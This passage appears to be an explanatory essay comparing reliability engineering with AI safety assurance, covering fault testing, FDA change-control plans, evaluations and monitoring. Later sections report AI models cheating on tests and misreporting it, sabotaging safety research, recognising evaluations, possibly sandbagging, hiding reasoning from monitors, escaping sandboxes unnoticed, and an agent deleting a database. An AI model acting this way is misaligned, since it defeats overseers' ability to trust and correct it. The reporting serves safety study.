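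Multiplying the scores can mislead, because they are only rankings. Losing every appointment, scored 10, 2 and 2, gets the same 40 as a slow page scored 2, 10 and 2. Engineers should deal with the most severe failures first, whatever the product of their scores. The list also contains only failures that somebody thought of, and each row usually covers one fault. AWS's empty address record in 2025 needed both a delayed program and a badly timed clean-up, and neither would have done much harm alone.

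Next, the engineer injects faults to test whether the program handles them. The engineer might stop a server, fill a disk, or disconnect the standby for ten minutes and then shut down the main database. Some of the tests should be false alarms, for which the right response is to do nothing.

Even if the program recovers in all 100 of these tests, the engineer can be 95% confident only that it fails less than about 3% of the time. Showing with the same confidence that coverage exceeds 99.8%, the level at which a fourth unit helped in the earlier example, would take about 1,500 trials without a failure. These figures apply only to the kinds of fault the engineer injected. A dry run of each recovery on live data, as in PILOT, can catch some of the failures that the tests miss.

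A staged release limits the damage from bugs that tests missed. Engineers first install the new version on one server and wait. If that server handles 1,000 requests an hour and a bug affects one request in 10,000, the bug has about a 10% chance of appearing in the first hour and a 91% chance within a day. Waiting longer helps catch rare bugs, but not bugs that appear only under heavy load or when every server runs the new version. Microsoft released its July fix gradually, and the fix still failed in November.

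The engineer also limits how much the program may change at once. *Design for Recovery*, a chapter by Joyner, McCune and colleagues based on experience at Google, recommends building an update system that can run as fast as anyone might ever need and then restraining it with adjustable limits. In an emergency, engineers can raise the limits on a system they use every day instead of switching to one they have hardly tried. The hospital might allow only one server out of service at a time. A faulty health check then can't take down all ten at once, but the program can still damage appointments one by one without breaking the limit. The same limit would delay recovery if six servers really failed together.

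Finally, the hospital needs a tested way to restore the previous version. The test should include appointments made under the new version, because the old code may not be able to read them. Rolling back can also reopen a security hole that the new version closed. Joyner and colleagues therefore reject both unlimited rollback and a ban on it. One of their compromises is a list of versions that the system must never reinstall. They find this hardest to arrange for components that install their own updates, because an attacker who alters such a component can make it reject the next update. A self-modifying program raises the same difficulty without an attacker, so the tools for restoring it should be kept where it can't access them.

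### Putting a number on human error

Nuclear plant analysts use a similar method to estimate how likely operators are to make mistakes. In SPAR-H, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 2005, they start with a 1% chance of a wrong diagnosis and a 0.1% chance of a wrong action, then multiply these by factors for conditions such as stress and complexity. High stress doubles the chance of a wrong diagnosis and a very complex situation multiplies it by five, so together they raise it from 1% to 10%.

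Incomplete procedures multiply it by another 20, and the result would be an impossible 200%. When three or more conditions are bad, SPAR-H therefore uses

p = 0.01M / (0.01(M − 1) + 1),

where M is the product of the factors. With M at 200, the chance is 67%. The correction keeps the answer below 100%, but it can't make the factors themselves more accurate, and these rest partly on expert judgement.

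An engineer can test a program against the same fault 1,500 times, but an operator would start to recognise the fault after a few attempts. The error estimate for the operator will therefore usually be rougher. An analyst can estimate the chance of error only for listed tasks, so both estimates leave out the rest.

Limits on change are useful for people too. Joyner and colleagues report that an internal analysis of Google's outages from 2015 to 2018 traced a meaningful fraction, though not most, to a single person's action in each case that no engineering or procedural check had covered. If the hospital restricts its repair program to one server at a time but lets an administrator restart all ten with one command, a comparison of the two will partly measure the effect of the administrator's missing limit.

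### Approval for a system that keeps changing

All these results apply to the version the engineer tested, so if the repair program writes itself a new rule, the 1,500 trials are evidence only about the earlier version. An engineer could repeat the tests for a program that changes once a month, but could hardly do so for an agent that adds to its memory after every task. The alternative is to approve a range of changes in advance, along with the test each must pass.

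The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise some changes to medical devices that use AI before the manufacturer makes them. The manufacturer submits a "predetermined change control plan" with its application to sell the device. According to the law firm Knobbe, the plan describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make and how it will assess them. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without new applications. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the FDA's guidance also covers labelling and quality systems, and sets out when a change still needs a new submission.

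In December 2022, Congress passed a law allowing the FDA to approve predetermined change control plans. The agency issued its first final guidance on AI devices in December 2024, according to Foley's *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions*. The current version, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), came out that August. The guidance is not legally enforceable in itself, so a manufacturer may propose another way to meet the law.

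The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements, after any "substantial modification" to a high-risk system. For a system that keeps learning in use, a change does not count as substantial if the provider determined it in advance and documented it at the first assessment. Providers must also reduce the risk that such a system will learn from its own biased outputs.

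As of late 2026, this rule is law but does not yet bind makers of medical AI. It was originally due to apply to AI in medical devices from August 2027, but in 2026 EU lawmakers moved to postpone that to August 2028.

An invented program that marks polyps during a colonoscopy shows how such a plan might divide changes.

| Proposed change | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| Retraining on images from the same colonoscopes, with a fixed test of polyps found and false alarms | Allowed in advance |
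| Adding a colonoscope that the plan names, with its own test | Allowed in advance |
| Releasing a retrained version that failed the test | Not allowed under the plan |
| Judging whether a polyp is cancerous | Fresh review, because the purpose is new |
| Letting the program choose its own test images | Fresh review, because the safeguard changes |

The wording of the test is important because small permitted losses can add up. Suppose the program finds 90% of polyps and the plan, to allow for chance, lets each update's detection rate fall up to one percentage point below that of the previous version. Ten permitted updates could bring the rate down to 80%. Comparing every update with the version that the regulator originally approved would prevent this. Repeated attempts also weaken the test. If a useless update has a 5% chance of passing by luck, a manufacturer that tries 20 of them has a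 64% chance of getting at least one through. Remedies include the shrinking error allowances described earlier and new test images for each attempt.

The hospital could write a similar plan for its repair program. The plan might let the program set the number of failed checks before a restart anywhere from three to ten, but require a review before the program uses a new kind of repair. Such plans suit a narrow task with a measurable result. They suit a general AI agent much less, because nobody can list everything a change might affect. For example, SE-Agent's programming notes also made it refuse fewer harmful requests.

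### Thresholds for AI that helps build AI

AI developers first ask whether a model is capable enough to need stronger safeguards. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds for self-improvement. A model reaches the "high" level if, compared with how OpenAI's researchers worked in 2024, it helps each of them as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would. It reaches the "critical" level if it can fully automate AI research. One sign of that would be developing each new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months. OpenAI requires tighter security at the high level, and at the critical level it would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

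A threshold like this resembles the severity column in the hospital's table. It describes how much a model could do, but doesn't estimate how often the model will cause harm or how often the safeguards will fail. It can also be hard to tell when a model has crossed the threshold. The earlier survey comparing OpenAI's newest model with a mid-career engineer is directly relevant to the "high" level, but opinions about usefulness may differ from measured output.

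Developers and public institutes also test how models behave. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. A model works as a research assistant in a simulated AI company, where it has chances to sabotage safety research. In a later round, AISI found that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 attempted sabotage unprompted, but Mythos Preview was about twice as likely as Opus 4.6 to continue sabotage already under way.

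Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that AISI ran five leading models through 475 tests each, and all five broke the rules on some tasks. When asked afterwards, they admitted wrongdoing less than half the time. The stronger models did not cheat more than the weaker ones, and AISI suspects that training matters more than ability. AISI treats the cheating rates as minimum figures because its detector may have missed some cases.

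Newer models can do much better. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs in tests by the security company Gray Swan, while several other current models cheated in at least 10%. Gray Swan warns that even a low rate adds up, because agents have many opportunities to cheat each day. If the chance of cheating were 0.8% at each opportunity and independent of the others, an agent would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 opportunities.

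### When a model suspects a test

Unlike a pressure sensor, a language model may behave differently when an engineer is testing it. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report by 凤凰网科技 on AISI's findings, reports that in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated.

Good test results are much weaker evidence of safety when a model can usually recognise tests. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 10% chance that a model is unsafe, and that an unsafe model misbehaves in 30% of the tests it mistakes for real work but in only 1% of those it recognises. If the model behaves well in ten tests and never recognises a test, the chance that it is unsafe falls to about 0.3%. If it recognises 96% of tests, the same results lower the chance only to about 8%.

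The real 96% does not measure how often the model behaved differently, because a model's reasoning can raise the possibility of a test without changing what the model does. Suspicion may also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI found that models which reasoned more about how they would be judged followed warnings more often in real work than in similar tests, according to РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ*, a Ukrainian news report. It is therefore hard to tell whether a test that the model recognises makes it look better or worse than it is.

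In its 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic accepts that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, and that they might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes how the company is trying to make its tests more realistic, partly by basing them on records of real internal work. But researchers have to judge a test's realism by whether the model seems to notice that it is being tested, and the model may notice without writing so.

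Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, wants outside evaluators to have access to a model's internal workings as well as its answers. Redwood Research suggests measuring how good a model is at avoiding detection to decide how far to trust an assessment that finds no problems. Outside evaluators can't always get even ordinary access. For example, AISI did not receive Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 before its release in September 2026, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

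### Monitoring agents at work

Testing before release matters less if somebody can catch a bad action in time. Developers often have one AI model monitor another by reading its commands and its chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem. If a repair agent writes that it will delete a database to clear an error, a monitor that reads this text can stop the agent before it issues the command. A monitor that reads only commands has to recognise the danger from the command alone.

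Both kinds of monitoring are getting harder. In *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026), Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 expert interviews and other evidence to predict that people's ability to oversee AI would erode unless developers intervened. In December, AISI published results from its tests of new models in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than expected.

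One of those properties is that models have needed to write down their reasoning to solve hard problems. 凤凰网科技 reports that, without writing out its working, GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model AISI had tested could do this for problems of about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figures for how often models leave content out without being told to.

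In another experiment, models tried to escape from a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what they can reach, while a monitor watched their commands but not their reasoning. In the sandbox with the weakest protection, Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in at most about 16% of all runs. AISI used a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught almost every attempt that needed the most complicated actions, which is the main reason to think such monitoring is still worthwhile.

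The trend may be hard to stop, because it seems to come with better models. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models that predict text better can also reason better without writing anything down. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can give a model more control over what it writes. OpenAI calls these imperfect indicators, but expects its models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning. This weakens its safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe enough, because they rely heavily on monitoring.

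Incident reviews uncover failure modes that nobody had thought to test for. In August 2026, AISI disclosed that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had taken sustained action against real people. It paused its riskiest tests, tightened control of internet access, began monitoring tests in real time and reconsidered their design. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes these changes and announces that most testing could resume. Such reviews work much like AWS's reports after an outage. They depend on somebody noticing the harm, and lessons from one model may not apply to the next.

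### What a machine-checked proof can guarantee

A proof avoids several of these problems because it holds whether or not the program detects that it is being tested. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, working with a company called Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs took a few weeks in all, whereas experts had previously needed years to do this for one large program.

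The work began with existing fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library large amounts of varied data to see whether it crashes. A fuzz test can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, since there are about 18 billion billion that are eight bytes long. Claude turned 239 of these tests into statements that the program would finish normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. It then wrote proofs of the statements, and a small, separate program called the Rocq kernel checked each step. Claude also found and patched bugs.

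EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover a single-threaded program compiled for RISC-V, a type of processor, with a fixed amount of memory and a model of how Linux behaves. They do not cover parts of a library that the fuzz test never calls. Most servers use other processors, so a hospital that compiled the same code for its own machines could not assume the guarantee still applied.

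A proof also cannot correct a wrong specification, the statement of what the program should do. The earlier function for the length of February never crashes, so a proof that it doesn't crash would be valid for the correct version and the faulty ones. If the specification required 29 days in every year divisible by four, the checker would accept a proof that the original faulty function was correct, even though that function is wrong about 1900.

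*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example in which an AI system had to express a false calculation in formal language: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 45. The system added the condition that x was a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false conclusion became provable. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification, also cite a benchmark in which AI-written specifications were almost always grammatical but matched the real software only about 46% of the time.

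A model seems to have more trouble working out what software is supposed to do than finding where it fails to do it. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026), Anthropic asked Mythos 5 to look for 21 known bugs by reasoning informally about correctness. It found eight when it had to work out what the software was supposed to do, and all 21 when the researchers told it the rule that the software broke. A person who writes the specification can still make mistakes. Metz observes in *Cyber Defence* that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use an application.

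Proof could still make self-repair safer if the repairer cannot change the specification. The hospital could require a proof that its repair program never takes more than one server out of service at a time, because that rule is easy to define. Proving that the program never restarts a healthy server would be harder, because somebody would first have to define "healthy". If an agent could rewrite the specification, weakening the rule might be easier than repairing the code. Tolmach and Klaus point to the same incentive for any agent rewarded for completing a proof.

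The checker could be faulty too. Programmers have written several independent versions of the kernel of Lean, another proof language, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* argues that a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. That is less certain than it sounds, because separately written programs often fail on the same hard cases. But a kernel is small, and for most software a mistake in the specification is much more likely to cause trouble.

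### Failures with no record

An engineer who assesses the hospital's service can look up how often disks fail and measure how often restarts work. Neither reliability engineers nor AI developers can observe a failure rate of one in a billion, but reliability engineers can calculate it from the known failure rates of the parts. AI developers have no comparable data for the chance that a model will sabotage research, and a figure measured on one model may not apply to its successor.

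A long record without failures is weaker evidence about an AI model than about a disk. If a model does 3,000 tasks without sabotage, an analyst can be 95% confident that its sabotage rate is below about one in 1,000, provided that those tasks are a fair sample of its future work. They are not a fair sample if the model behaves differently when it has more access or when its inputs suggest that nobody is monitoring it. AI developers therefore also need arguments about what the model could do and whether anyone would catch it. These arguments are more open to dispute than a failure rate, and combining them into one precise number would hide the dispute.

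Reliability engineers also sometimes lack a failure rate in advance, as with the race condition between AWS's programs. AWS could find and change the faulty step afterwards, but AI developers often can't identify the part of a model that produced a bad decision.

### Should a person approve each change?

Human approval can catch failures that no test anticipated, because a reviewer may know things about the service that the agent doesn't. Requiring approval would probably have saved PocketOS's database, since almost anyone would have questioned a request to delete a storage volume during a routine task.

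The objection to human review is that people can't keep up. By October 2026, Anthropic had found more than 29,000 possible vulnerabilities in other organisations' software but had manually reviewed only about 6,000, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* reports. Anthropic said human checking was its bottleneck and sent nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports to maintainers who had asked for them, which left the maintainers to do the checking. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, analysed 34 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 did not describe real vulnerabilities.

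Reviewers can also start approving requests out of habit. Suppose an agent asks for permission 200 times a day and one request in 1,000 is harmful. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each request works for six hours and 40 minutes a day and sees, on average, one harmful request every five days. The studies of operators' attention suggest that few people would stay alert in that job, and a tired reviewer who approved everything would be right 99.9% of the time.

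If only five of those requests a day are irreversible, the reviewer could spend ten minutes on each and finish within an hour. The agent could handle the rest within fixed limits, with a tested way to undo its actions. The hospital would require approval for deleting data or changing the repair program's own tests and permissions, but not for restarting one server. The agent must not decide which requests are irreversible, since it may guess wrongly, as PocketOS's agent did. If a fault leaves no time for review, the hospital would have to approve the response beforehand and test it like any other repair.
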